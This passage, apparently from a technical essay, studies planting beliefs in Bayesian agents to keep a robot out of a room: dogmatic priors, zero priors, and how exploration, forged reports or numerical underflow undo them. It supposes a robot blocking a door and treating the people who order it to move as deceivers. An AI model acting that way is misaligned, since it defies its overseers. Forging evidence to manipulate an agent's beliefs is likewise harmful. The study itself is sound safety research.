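The log odds rise in a straight line, so designers who can read them could estimate the slope after five or ten reports and replace the prior or shut the door well before the robot reaches its threshold. Designers who watched only the probability or the robot's behaviour would see almost no change over the first ten reports and then a collapse over the next ten. Designers therefore get the early warning only if the agent keeps its probabilities in a form that people can read.

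A robot with a small ε also fails fairly benignly. It can condition on every report it receives and ends up with a true belief about the room, whereas a robot with a prior of zero may have to adopt strange explanations for what it sees.

However, the belief fails just when the robot becomes well informed. A robot that can search the building's records, question other robots and choose good tests will gather 20 bits of evidence quickly, and the same abilities probably make it more dangerous inside the room. The planted belief lasts longest in robots that know little and could do little harm. Anyone who wants the robot in the room can also weaken the belief faster by forging reports, since ten forged intact reports would bring the robot to even odds if it took them for genuine.

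Squaring ε doesn't help much with either problem, so designers should rely on a small probability only if they control the flow of evidence and need the belief for a limited time. If repairs to the room take a week and the robot's only evidence is one of these reports a day, a prior of one in a million keeps the robot short of even odds until the repairs are finished. The same prior would be a poor choice for a robot that reads the full maintenance log on its first morning.

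## Keeping a planted belief alive because the agent never tests it

The previous section's lifetime formula assumes that evidence keeps reaching the robot. If none arrives, the belief lasts forever, even if D started at probability 0.01. Designers could cut off the evidence themselves, or they could plant a belief that makes the robot avoid it because every action that would reveal the truth looks too dangerous to try. Leike and Hutter proved that designers can build such a belief into a universal prior without giving any environment probability zero.

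### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts from a policy π, a rule that picks an action for every possible history. π can be any policy that a computer program can carry out, such as "do the ordinary work and never enter the room". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the average reward the agent expects from it, with later rewards counting for less, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

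Let ξ be the ordinary universal mixture, which averages the forecasts of all computable environments using the weights of a universal prior. Leike and Hutter add one more environment, ν:

- As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the agent's first departure from π onwards, ν produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step, forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.

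The agent's new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number that the designers choose. (In the previous section ε stood for the prior of D. In this one it sets how poor the agent's prospects must become before it might leave π.) The new mixture is still universal, because ξ gives every computable environment some weight and ξ′ only shrinks those weights. The weights on ν and ξ add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior permits.

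The proof that this agent sticks to π takes three steps:

1. Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen a history h. Since ν copies ξ on such histories, ν(h) = ξ(h), and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Conditioning leaves their relative weights where they started. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, on the first day and on the millionth.
2. If the agent goes on following π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so π is worth the same under ξ′ as under ξ.
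3. If the agent departs from π, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1. The departure is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

As long as π is worth more than ε, following π is the only optimal choice. Leike and Hutter called this the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell can make the agent follow any policy.

With ε = 0.01, the weights are about 0.9901 on ν and 0.0099 on ξ, so the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from leaving π. If it expects 0.3 from π, it won't try anything else, even if ξ predicts that an alternative would earn the full reward of 1 at every step. In the previous section, about 17 reports were enough to overcome a prior of one in a million for D. The dogmatic agent gives the ordinary mixture a much larger weight, almost 1%, but that weight can stay the same forever because the agent never tests the planted belief.

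The agent still learns about whatever happens while it follows π, and it comes to predict its own policy's rewards correctly. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a Bayesian agent therefore eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the expected payoff. It need not learn what rewards its other options would have given. In Leike and Hutter's example, a game gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3, even though random guessing would average 1/2.

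The original construction requires the class of environments to include ξ. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adapted the proof to classes that don't include it, by giving every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The twin gets much more weight than the original. Designers with a small table of possible worlds could add a twin for each row in the same way. While the robot followed π, evidence could then shift weight from one row to another, but not between a row and its twin.

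### How the agent breaks out

The guarantee ends when the value of π falls to ε or below, because the agent then has little to lose. With ε = 0.01, it leaves π only if π is worth less than about 0.0099 times the best alternative's expected value under ξ. If that expected value is 0.5, the value of π has to fall below about 0.005. A robot could reach that point if its ordinary work ran out or if it expected its owners to scrap it. Designers can make this rarer by choosing a smaller ε. If they divide ε by 1,000, the robot's prospects have to be about 1,000 times worse before it breaks out.

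The agent also has to care about the distant future and believe that it could not recover from its mistake. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it looks only one step ahead, because "no threat of hell can deter it". They also describe an exception where mistakes are always recoverable. In an ergodic Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent that considers only such environments ends up acting optimally if its planning horizon also grows without limit. This suggests that a belief that the room merely dents robots would not keep a sufficiently patient robot out forever, because the value of finding out would eventually outweigh the expected damage.

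### When one trial is worth the risk

In decision theory, the "value of information" is the expected benefit of learning something before making later choices. A Bayesian agent that plans ahead takes this benefit into account automatically, so the robot might risk a visit just to learn whether the room is safe.

Suppose the robot does 10 units of work a day and has 1,000 working days left. A shortcut through the room would add 1 unit a day if the room is harmless. No reports reach the robot, and a single visit would settle the question. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

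If the robot considered only the first visit, it would compare a gain of 1 unit with a loss of 10,000, so it would need odds of more than 10,000 to 1 on D before going in. But by surviving, it would also learn that it could use the shortcut every day, which is worth 1,000 units in total. That lowers the odds it needs to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. A robot that gives D a probability of 0.01 still stays out, because the expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units and the expected loss is 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900. It learns nothing by staying out, so P(D) is the same the next day. It has one fewer day left, but this reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

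More generally, let v be the robot's ordinary daily output and g the extra daily output from a harmless room. A trial is worthwhile when

P(D) × (v + g) > v.

With P(D) at 0.01, the robot goes in only if a harmless room would make it about 100 times as productive:

| Ordinary daily output (v) | Extra daily output if the room is harmless (g) | Expected daily output if the robot tries the room | Does it go in? |
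|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.1 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0101 | Yes |

The bottom row shows Leike and Hutter's escape condition. The room offers no more than in the top row, but the robot's ordinary work is now worth so little that taking the risk makes sense.

This calculation covers only the dangerous test. If the robot could get a reliable answer by asking another robot, it would have a 1% chance of learning about a benefit worth 1,000 units, so the answer would be worth up to 10 units, or a full day's work. A robot that believes only entering is fatal therefore still has a good reason to investigate from outside. A much smaller P(D) would remove that reason, as the previous section showed. Leike and Hutter's ν also deters the questions, unless π includes asking them.

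### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists had found agents that stop learning in a similar way about thirty years earlier. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which a seller faces one of two demand curves and does not know which. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both probabilities are 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller learns nothing from sales at that price. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds expects a customer to buy with probability 1 − 0.5p. The price that earns the most from the next customer is then 1, and a seller who considers only the next sale will charge it forever.

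An agent that plans ahead may still never learn the truth. McLennan's *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (1984) showed that for some pairs of demand curves, a seller who values future profits and follows the optimal policy may never learn which curve is true. Easley and Kiefer's *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) found that an agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not always to the truth, and that incomplete learning is sometimes optimal. Their *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989) showed that under some nearly optimal policy the agent always learns everything it could, while other nearly optimal policies can lead to very different long-run outcomes. Designers therefore can't tell from a robot's good performance whether it will ever test the room.

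In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) call this a learning trap and prove that it can occur when the agent cares about the future but discounts it heavily enough. For a robot that receives no reports, staying outside the room is the uninformative action, like charging a price of 1. The economists' sellers can get stuck even when nobody has planted a false belief, so designers should expect some agents to keep mistaken beliefs that nobody intended.

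### What undoes the protection

The robot in the trial calculation received no reports from other robots. If it had, P(D) would have risen as in the previous section. With the dogmatic prior, reports don't have this effect, because ν predicts the same reports as ξ. The agent can learn that the room is safe for every other robot and still expect hell if it goes in itself, like the robot in the second section that assigned probability zero to its own survival.

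Accidents can also end the belief. If a motor fault carries the robot into the room, it survives and P(D) jumps to 1. If such faults happen once every 10,000 days on average, about one robot in ten would discover the truth within 1,000 days. The dogmatic prior survives some of these accidents, because ν punishes only the actions that the agent selects. A robot that selects its usual route but ends up in the room because of a faulty wheel has not departed from π. But if the fault changed the selection itself, and the robot then received any reward above 0, that reward would have probability zero under ν. All the weight would move permanently to ξ, and the agent would no longer expect punishment for leaving π.

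Designers can cause the same thing deliberately by making an agent explore. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a long stretch as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. They proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. The true environment keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying the actions that are best in it.

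If the robot's P(D) is 0.01, each draw has a 1% chance of picking the harmless room and sending the robot in, so it will take about 100 draws on average to discover the truth. At one in a million, it will take about a million draws. The time needed is proportional to 1/P(D), whereas with incoming reports it grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(D). A small prior therefore protects the belief much better against this kind of exploration than against reports, especially if each draw commits the robot for a month.

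BayesExp, another exploring agent, investigates whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that shrinks over time. With P(D) at 0.01, the robot expects to gain 0.08 bits from visiting the room, and this amount stays the same for as long as it stays out. Once the threshold falls below 0.08 bits, the robot goes in while still 99% sure that the room will destroy it. Leike and Hutter criticised BayesExp for this kind of behaviour, because it has to take actions that it knows are probably extremely harmful or dangerous.

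Exploration also makes an agent test beliefs that are true. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores enough to eventually become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. The theorem assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. On the same principle, a robot that explores until it discovers that the restricted room is harmless would eventually also test its true belief that the furnace next door is dangerous.

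Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. If the mentor never enters the room, Mentee won't enter it while exploring either. Designers who want a robot to explore without losing the planted belief could therefore use a mentor that stays out of the room, though reports about the room could still reach Mentee.

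### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the result to agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with their observations. They prove that any combination of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium in their general setting, which allows several agents and uncertainty about rewards. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and nothing it sees contradicts them. The proof relies on beliefs about what would happen after actions the agents never take.

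Meulemans and colleagues conclude that giving the truth a positive prior probability isn't enough to ensure that a Bayesian agent eventually acts well. They write that the value of information is often too weak to overcome a dogmatic belief in catastrophe.

The trap can be worse for an agent that predicts its own actions. An ordinary dogmatic agent thinks that deviating from its policy would cause a disaster, but an agent that models itself can treat deviating as evidence that it is already in a low-reward world. For example, the robot might reason that robots like it never approach the door, so if it is doing so, something must already have gone badly wrong with it. It then has a reason to turn back even if it doesn't think the room causes damage.

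Thompson sampling might free an agent from a planted belief it never tests, but Meulemans and colleagues leave its adaptation for future work and warn that random exploration could incapacitate the agent. They describe safe exploration that also overcomes dogmatic beliefs as an open problem.

### Locking in the wrong policy

The proof works for any computable policy π whose value exceeds ε, so if the designers make a mistake in π, the robot will keep following the mistaken policy. Leike and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average value across all computable environments, weighted by an ordinary universal prior. They show that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also show that for some universal priors, "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy.

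Suppose π sends the robot along a route where it leaves crates against a fire door, and this earns it 0.3 when a better route would earn 0.9. The robot will keep using the worse route because it expects hell if it switches, and it can still expect this after reading reports of other robots doing better on the better route. Designers who checked its forecasts against events would find nothing wrong, because it accurately predicts the results of its own policy.

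The dogmatic prior may not look strange either, because with ε = 0.01, a program written for the ordinary universal computer needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the one that defines this prior. Leike and Hutter considered excluding bad priors by requiring short translations in both directions, but found that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference computer.

Designers can undo the belief by making the robot select one action that π forbids and letting it collect a reward. This is an advantage over a prior of zero, under which a forced visit to the room would be an event with probability zero. But the dogmatic prior is also fragile, because ν treats every departure from π alike. If the robot turned left instead of right in a corridor and earned a reward, it would stop believing in ν, including what ν predicts about the room.

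The designers can avoid much of this with a narrower ν, which copies ξ until the robot chooses to enter the room and gives zero reward forever after that. The same proof then works with a single forbidden action. The weights stay fixed while the robot stays out, and entering is worth at most 0.0099, so the robot stays out as long as some other course of action is worth more than 0.01. It can change its route, move the crates and ask other robots about the room, because none of their answers would be evidence against ν. The designers still have to be right that the robot should stay out.

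## Giving a hidden fact zero probability and predicting what the agent believes instead

The case for giving D a probability of zero is that no report can then raise it, including forged reports that could raise a small prior. Arguments can't raise it either, because a Bayesian agent treats an argument it hears as another observation. A small prior can't guarantee this, which matters to designers who expect their robot to become a better investigator or expect someone to try to talk it into entering the room.

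The guarantee covers only D. Each report still moves probability among the hypotheses the designers kept, as long as at least one of them gives the report a nonzero probability. If none does, the report is a null event. Designers who choose zero therefore need to predict what the robot will believe instead.

### The agent that can't believe in Kennedy's assassination

Stuart Armstrong imagined an agent that gives zero prior probability to the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. Before the shooting, the agent is reckless. If it ran Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home because it would be certain that no one could assassinate him.

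After the shooting, the agent explains away all the evidence that Kennedy was killed. It concludes that the films are fakes, the witnesses are deluded and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. It even treats the familiar conspiracy theories about the killing as part of a cover-up, because in all of them somebody killed Kennedy.

Over time, the agent tries and fails to expose the conspirators, and it stops expecting anyone to confess. It reasons that conspirators who have faked the evidence this well will probably keep doing so, and it begins to expect new evidence to point to an assassination too. Its forecasts are now close to a normal agent's, although its belief about Kennedy hasn't changed.

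If the agent investigates thoroughly enough, it will consider a perfect and undetectable conspiracy less likely than a miracle. It might decide that Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. The agent then looks for other miracles, finds none, and settles on a single unrepeatable one that left no physical trace. Armstrong concludes that the zero probability has lost its effect in practice, though not in theory.

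He predicted a worse outcome for the AI that behaves well given that the US president has died on a 1 April. The third fix he rejected was to make the AI believe in the death whatever the evidence. This AI has to believe that a vast conspiracy is hiding the death, and that the conspiracy is more powerful each time the AI fails to find it. If someone shows the AI evidence that the laws of physics make impossible to fake, it starts to doubt the laws of physics. It then behaves in a way that would be good in a world of invisible conspiracies and strange physics, but could be dangerous in the real one.

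The false belief also leads to false beliefs about related facts. Armstrong supposes that the vice president is a warmonger, so the president's death would have led to a nuclear war that destroyed Paris. Even if the AI walks around an intact Paris, it must conclude that somebody has hidden the crater and put up fake buildings.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, an agent whose prior leaves out the truth eventually concentrates its belief on the remaining hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which are the ones that best predict the observations.

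The reason is a short calculation. Let P be the real distribution of reports, and let Q and R be two hypotheses that the prior still allows. After n independent reports,

log odds of Q against R ≈ starting log odds + n × (KL(P, R) − KL(P, Q)).

If Q is nearer to the truth than R, the last term grows with every report and eventually outweighs any advantage R had in prior probability. D has zero divergence, so it would have become more probable than both if its prior probability were not zero. The "nearest" hypothesis is only the one that best predicts what the agent sees, so it can be far-fetched.

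*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives explicit conditions for a modern version. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The nearest hypothesis must have a finite divergence from the truth, so it can't assign zero probability to anything that really happens. The prior must put enough probability near that hypothesis, and the set of hypotheses must not be too complex. These last two conditions are easy to meet with a short list of hypotheses like the robot's.

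Berk also found that the final set can contain several hypotheses and that the agent may never settle on one. Suppose reports read "intact" half the time, but the only hypotheses left predict 20% and 80%. Each report moves the log odds between them by 2 bits, with equal probability in either direction. The robot would drift back and forth forever, almost certain of one hypothesis for long periods and then of the other.

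### The restricted room with three explanations left

The robot again gets independent reports that read "intact" with probability 0.8, because the room is harmless. Its designers have given D probability zero and left three hypotheses. (The numbers are invented, as before, and the arithmetic on them comes from no source.)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that a report reads "intact" | KL divergence from the truth, in bits |
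|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planted belief: the room destroys every robot, and "intact" reports are mistakes | Almost 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Staged exits: the room destroys every robot, and somebody sends out replacements | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Local accident: the room destroys every robot, and some unexplained quirk of this one doorway puts most of them back together | 10^−12 | 0.8 | 0 |

Staging starts 13.3 bits behind the plain belief and gains an average of 1.2 − 0.28 = 0.92 bits on it per report, so it becomes more probable after about 15 reports. The accident starts 26.6 bits behind staging and gains an average of 0.28 bits on it per report, so it becomes more probable than staging after about 96. The standard deviations across runs are about 3 and 28 reports.

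This is what the robot believes along the way if its log odds move at their average rates:

| Reports received | Plain planted belief | Staged exits | Local accident | Chance it gives the next report of reading "intact" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10^−12 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Almost 0 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Almost 0 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Almost 0 | 0.49 |
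| 50 | Almost 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 96 | Almost 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 120 | Almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The robot goes through the same stages as the Kennedy agent. For about 80 reports it thinks somebody is deceiving it and expects fewer intact robots than it sees. After 120 reports it forecasts correctly, and P(D) is still zero. If the designers had left the accident out of the prior, the robot would have believed in staging and forecast 50% forever.

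Armstrong's AI that doubts the laws of physics also fits this pattern. We can add a fourth hypothesis, with a prior of one in a billion, that physics has broken down generally. It predicts the reports as well as the local accident does, but it also gives the robot a 1% chance each day of noticing something impossible elsewhere. At one report a day, it overtakes staging after about 63 days. It loses only 0.0145 bits to the local accident on each day that the robot notices nothing impossible elsewhere, so it remains the most probable hypothesis until about day 687. The robot ends up with the more harmless belief in a single local accident, but it first spends well over a year believing that physics is unreliable everywhere.

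A more careful robot would avoid this by running daily experiments that would show something odd half the time if physics were broken. Each normal result would count one bit against the broken-physics hypothesis, more than the 0.28 bits it gains on staging, so it would never become the most probable hypothesis. The Kennedy agent did much the same when it searched for other miracles.

### When a small probability acts like zero

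Rival explanations also matter when designers choose a small ε. When the plain planted belief was its only rival, a D that started at one in a million reached even odds after about 17 reports. If the prior also includes staged exits, D takes about 24 reports to catch up with them too. A rival that fits the evidence less well than D only delays the robot in coming to believe D.

A rival that fits equally well can stop it altogether. Suppose the stagers are good enough to make reports read "intact" 80% of the time. Every report then has the same probability under staging as under D, so the ratio between them never changes. If r is the total prior of all the rivals that fit as well as D, P(D) approaches

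ε / (ε + r)

and no higher, however many reports arrive. With ε at one in a million and r at 0.0001, the limit is about 1%.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a reported case of this in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*. In a card-guessing experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance would give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations, someone who didn't think telepathy especially improbable beforehand would now give it a probability with more than 100 nines right after the decimal point.

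Jaynes had given telepathy a small positive prior, about one in ten billion, but he remained unconvinced. The experimenters might have made recording mistakes, missed a hidden mirror, left out her bad days or invented the data. Each of these would explain the results about as well as telepathy, and he found each more plausible beforehand. More data of the same kind would only strengthen his belief in deception. To convince him, the experimenters would have to bring the combined probability of these explanations below that of telepathy.

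He had also been doubted himself. When he and a colleague reported that their method of analysing signals was orders of magnitude better than the usual one, other researchers found it easier to believe that they were charlatans. He and his colleague overcame this by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could test the method on their own data.

Designers could use a small ε in the same way. If the local accident has a prior of 10^−12 and D has one of 10^−15, ordinary reports will never raise P(D) above about 0.001. But if the designers later want the robot to know the truth, they can show it evidence that the accident doesn't explain. A test result a million times more probable under D than under the accident would move the odds from 1,000 to 1 against D to 1,000 to 1 in its favour. This would be impossible with a zero prior. The disadvantage of a small prior is that anyone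 else who can produce such evidence can also change the robot's mind.

To set ε this way, designers need to know the best rival's prior. They can read it off a small table, but it would be hard to estimate for an agent that invents its own explanations.

### Correct forecasts and untried actions

After 120 reports, the robot with the zero prior forecasts the next report almost as well as one that believes D. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the theorem of that name, by Blackwell and Dubins, covers all future observations, not just the next one. Under absolute continuity, the largest gap between the true probability and the agent's probability for any future event shrinks to zero, with probability 1.

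The robot meets the condition because the local accident has a positive prior and predicts exactly the same reports as D. Without the accident, the condition would fail, and the robot would forever disagree completely with the truth about the long-run frequency. Unlike Berk's theorem, this theorem doesn't need independent observations.

Forecasts can still become accurate when the theorem doesn't apply. QuantEcon simulates two agents who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. Both spread their probability over every possible bias and give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this coin. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some long-run events still differ by 23 points.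 An agent's next few predictions can therefore seem normal while it still expects a noticeably different future.

All these results concern only what the agent observes after the actions it actually takes. As with the dogmatic prior, the agent may never learn what other actions would lead to, and *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes that the agent's model of the world may not converge to the truth either.

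This can help the designers. If the robot believes that the local accident doesn't work on it, it can predict every report correctly and still stay out, like the robot whose prior ruled out only its own survival.

However, the designers have to put that clause in. Suppose the robot splits the accident's tiny prior evenly between a version that would save it and a version that wouldn't. Every report is equally likely under both versions, so the split stays even. After 120 reports, the robot gives itself about a 50% chance of coming out intact. If its owners will scrap it tomorrow and it goes in once its chance of survival passes 1%, it would enter after about 75 reports. At that point, P(D) would be zero and the robot would still be about 98% sure of staging. The denial should therefore cover every hypothesis in which this robot survives.

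Agents whose hypotheses form a continuum have a further problem, because Bayesian updating can favour one explanation over another that fits the data equally well. Jin (2026) studies such agents in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*. In one example, a worker with a poor career could have no ability, or she could have ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. The first explanation requires one quantity to take an exact value, and the second requires two. Jin proves that updating favours explanations that require fewer exact values, and also those that still fit when these values are slightly off. The worker ends up blaming her lack of ability, although her data never favoured that explanation over the other.

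Designers could lose a planted belief this way. If the robot's model has one setting for how deadly the room is and another for how well the accident repairs the damage, the robot may come to favour a simpler explanation over one that needs the two to match exactly. If the robot's own chance of survival is a separate setting that no report gives evidence about, the planted belief doesn't depend on such a coincidence, and the robot's beliefs about that setting should stay roughly as the designers set them.

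### Whether the zero is undone in practice

Armstrong expects his agent to reach normal forecasts as long as the world is complex and random enough. In the room example, this required a hypothesis with a prior of 10^−12 that happened to match the truth exactly. An agent with a vast range of hypotheses probably has a similar one. A robot with a small, hand-built model probably doesn't, and such models are also where it is easiest to assign a probability of exactly zero. That robot will settle on the best explanation it has, even if it predicts badly.

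The agent also has to find evidence against the conspiracy. In the example, the staging hypothesis failed because it predicted the wrong frequency of intact robots. A robot that allowed for stagers with any success rate would soon learn that the rate was 80%. Allowing any rate lowers the log-odds of staging relative to the local accident by only about half a bit each time the number of reports doubles, so it would take more than 10^16 reports for the local accident to become the more probable explanation. The robot would forecast well but still believe in the stagers. It would stop believing in them only if it searched where it should have found them and found nothing.

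Whether the agent searches depends partly on what it already believes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that when an agent's actions affect its data, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the data from the mix of actions it has taken so far. A robot that only watches the door may therefore settle on a different explanation from one that searches the building. It may also never settle, because Jin shows that an agent can cycle between actions forever, even if one of its hypotheses is exactly right. For example, watching the door might convince the robot to search the building, and searching might convince it to go back to the door.

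The kind of fact matters even more. Kennedy's death is in the past, so an agent that accepts every trace of it can expect the same future as everyone else while disagreeing about what caused those traces. The room, by contrast, will still be harmless tomorrow, and that affects what would happen to the robot inside. Armstrong warns that a false fact may not control an agent forever, and his example supports this for facts about the past. A false belief about a danger can keep controlling the robot as long as the robot never tests it and no remaining hypothesis makes going in look safe.

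Even where Armstrong is right, the agent may do harm before its forecasts become normal. The earlier limit on total log loss also applies to an agent that acts because, as Cohen and colleagues note, predicting the results of one's own policy reduces to ordinary sequence prediction. When D has zero prior probability, the limit depends on the prior of the rival hypothesis that matches D. For the accident, the limit is log2(10^12), or 39.9 bits. The robot loses about 17 bits while it holds the plain planted belief and about 23 while it believes in staging.

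But a single bad forecast can cause harm that later learning can't undo. The Kennedy agent makes its worst mistake at the start, when its false belief leads it to dismiss a real danger and send the bodyguards home. The robot believes in a danger that doesn't exist, so at first it is merely too careful with itself.

It could still cause trouble for others. A robot that values its colleagues and thinks the room is destroying them might block the door from the first day. Once it believes in staging, it might also treat the people who tell it to move as part of the deception. At one report a day, that period would last nearly twelve weeks.

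## Setting rules for an observation that had probability zero

The robots in the previous section always had some hypothesis left that could explain what they saw. Suppose the designers keep only one, that the room destroys every robot and nothing intact ever comes out. If the watching robot then sees another robot roll out undamaged, it has observed a null event, one it had given probability zero, and the formula for conditioning gives 0/0. Its next action depends on its fallback belief, which is what its designers have set it to believe after a null event.

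### What an unprepared program does

If the designers haven't set a fallback belief, the robot's behavior depends on programming details that have nothing to do with the room. Some programming languages stop with an error at a division by zero, and the robot halts wherever it is. Standard floating-point arithmetic instead returns "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. The robot then stays out if its rule is "enter if P(D) > 0.999, otherwise stay out", but goes in if its rule is "stay out if P(D) ≤ 0.999, otherwise enter", even though the two rules are equivalent for any ordinary probability.

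Programmers often guard against the error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Every hypothesis then gets a posterior of zero, every action has an expected value of zero, and the robot probably does whatever comes first in its list of actions. Or they might make the program skip any observation it can't process, which leaves the planted belief in place and the robot outside. (A correction term in one shutdown design can become undefined for the same reason, as the next section explains.)

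### Zeros that nobody chose

A robot can also end up with 0 / 0 when its designers gave D a small positive probability, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, 1 minus 10^−17 rounds to exactly 1. If the designers choose 10^−17 for D, but the robot stores only the probability of the planted belief and calculates P(D) as 1 minus that number, it gets zero.

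Long records cause a different problem, called underflow. The smallest positive number in the 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^−324, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The earlier reports read "intact" with probability 0.8 if D is true and 0.2 if it is false. If a program multiplies these probabilities together, the product for the false hypothesis reaches zero first. The product for the true one reaches zero after about 1,500 reports, and the program then divides zero by zero.

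Rescaling the probabilities after each report keeps the leading hypothesis's probability from rounding to zero, but it doesn't protect the others. If the room were deadly, the probability of hypothesis D, starting at one in a million, would reach exactly zero after about 880 reports. If somebody then made the room safe, the robot could never learn that it was. Storing log odds avoids this, although the robot would still need about as many new reports to reverse its conclusion as it took to reach it.

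Particle filters produce zeros much faster. A particle filter represents a belief by a set of samples called particles, each a complete guess about the world. After an observation, the program weights the particles by how well they predicted it and draws a new set using those weights. With 1,000 particles and a prior of one in a million for D, about 999 robots in 1,000 start with no particle for D. A prior of 0.01 gives D about ten particles, but D can still lose them all. Two false reports of destroyed robots divide the odds on D by 16, which leaves an expected 0.6 particles for D and a roughly even chance that the next draw contains none.

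The filter can only copy particles it already has, so a lost hypothesis stays lost unless the program can create new particles. Engineers therefore often add a few random particles at every step. The distribution they draw these particles from then acts as a fallback belief.

### Doubting the evidence doesn't help

Designers might hope to avoid the problem by never letting the robot be certain of what it saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of E to q without making E certain, then

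new P(A) = q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not E),

where the conditional probabilities come from the agent's old beliefs. The robot might decide it is 90% likely that it saw an intact robot. But if P(E) was zero, P(A | E) is still 0 / 0, a point that Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, makes about Jeffrey's rule in general. If P(E) was somewhere between 0 and 1, the rule works, but P(D | E) and P(D | not E) are both zero and so is any average of them.

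The designers could also use the rule to set the probability of D itself to 0.7. The robot would then need P(A | D) for each of its other beliefs A, which is also 0 / 0 because D has a zero prior.

### Conditioning on a measurement

Statisticians routinely condition on events of probability zero. If a weight can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact reading has probability zero, yet a reading of 2.317 kilograms is still good evidence. Andrey Kolmogorov, who axiomatized probability theory in 1933, handled this by conditioning on the whole measurement Y instead of on one reading. His conditional probability is a function that assigns a value P(A | Y = y) to every reading y. Integrating this function over any set of readings, weighted by the probability distribution of Y, must give the probability that A is true and the reading falls in that set.

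If P(D) is zero, all these averages must be zero. P(D | Y = y) must then be zero for every reading, except possibly on a set of readings with total probability zero. The sight of an intact robot is in that set, so Kolmogorov's definition allows any posterior for D from 0 to 1 after that observation.

The weight is easier to handle because other possible readings lie close to it. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) explains that a statistician can condition on a small interval around a reading, which has positive probability, and then shrink the interval. An arbitrary event with probability zero has no natural choice of surrounding events.

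The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows how much that choice matters. Suppose you pick a point at random on a globe, with equal areas equally likely, and learn that it lies on a particular circle through both poles. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on how you approximate the circle. If you use a band of constant width, the probability tends to 1/3 as the band gets thinner, because a third of the circle's length lies that close to the equator. It tends to 1/2 if you use thin slices between neighbouring meridians, which are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles.

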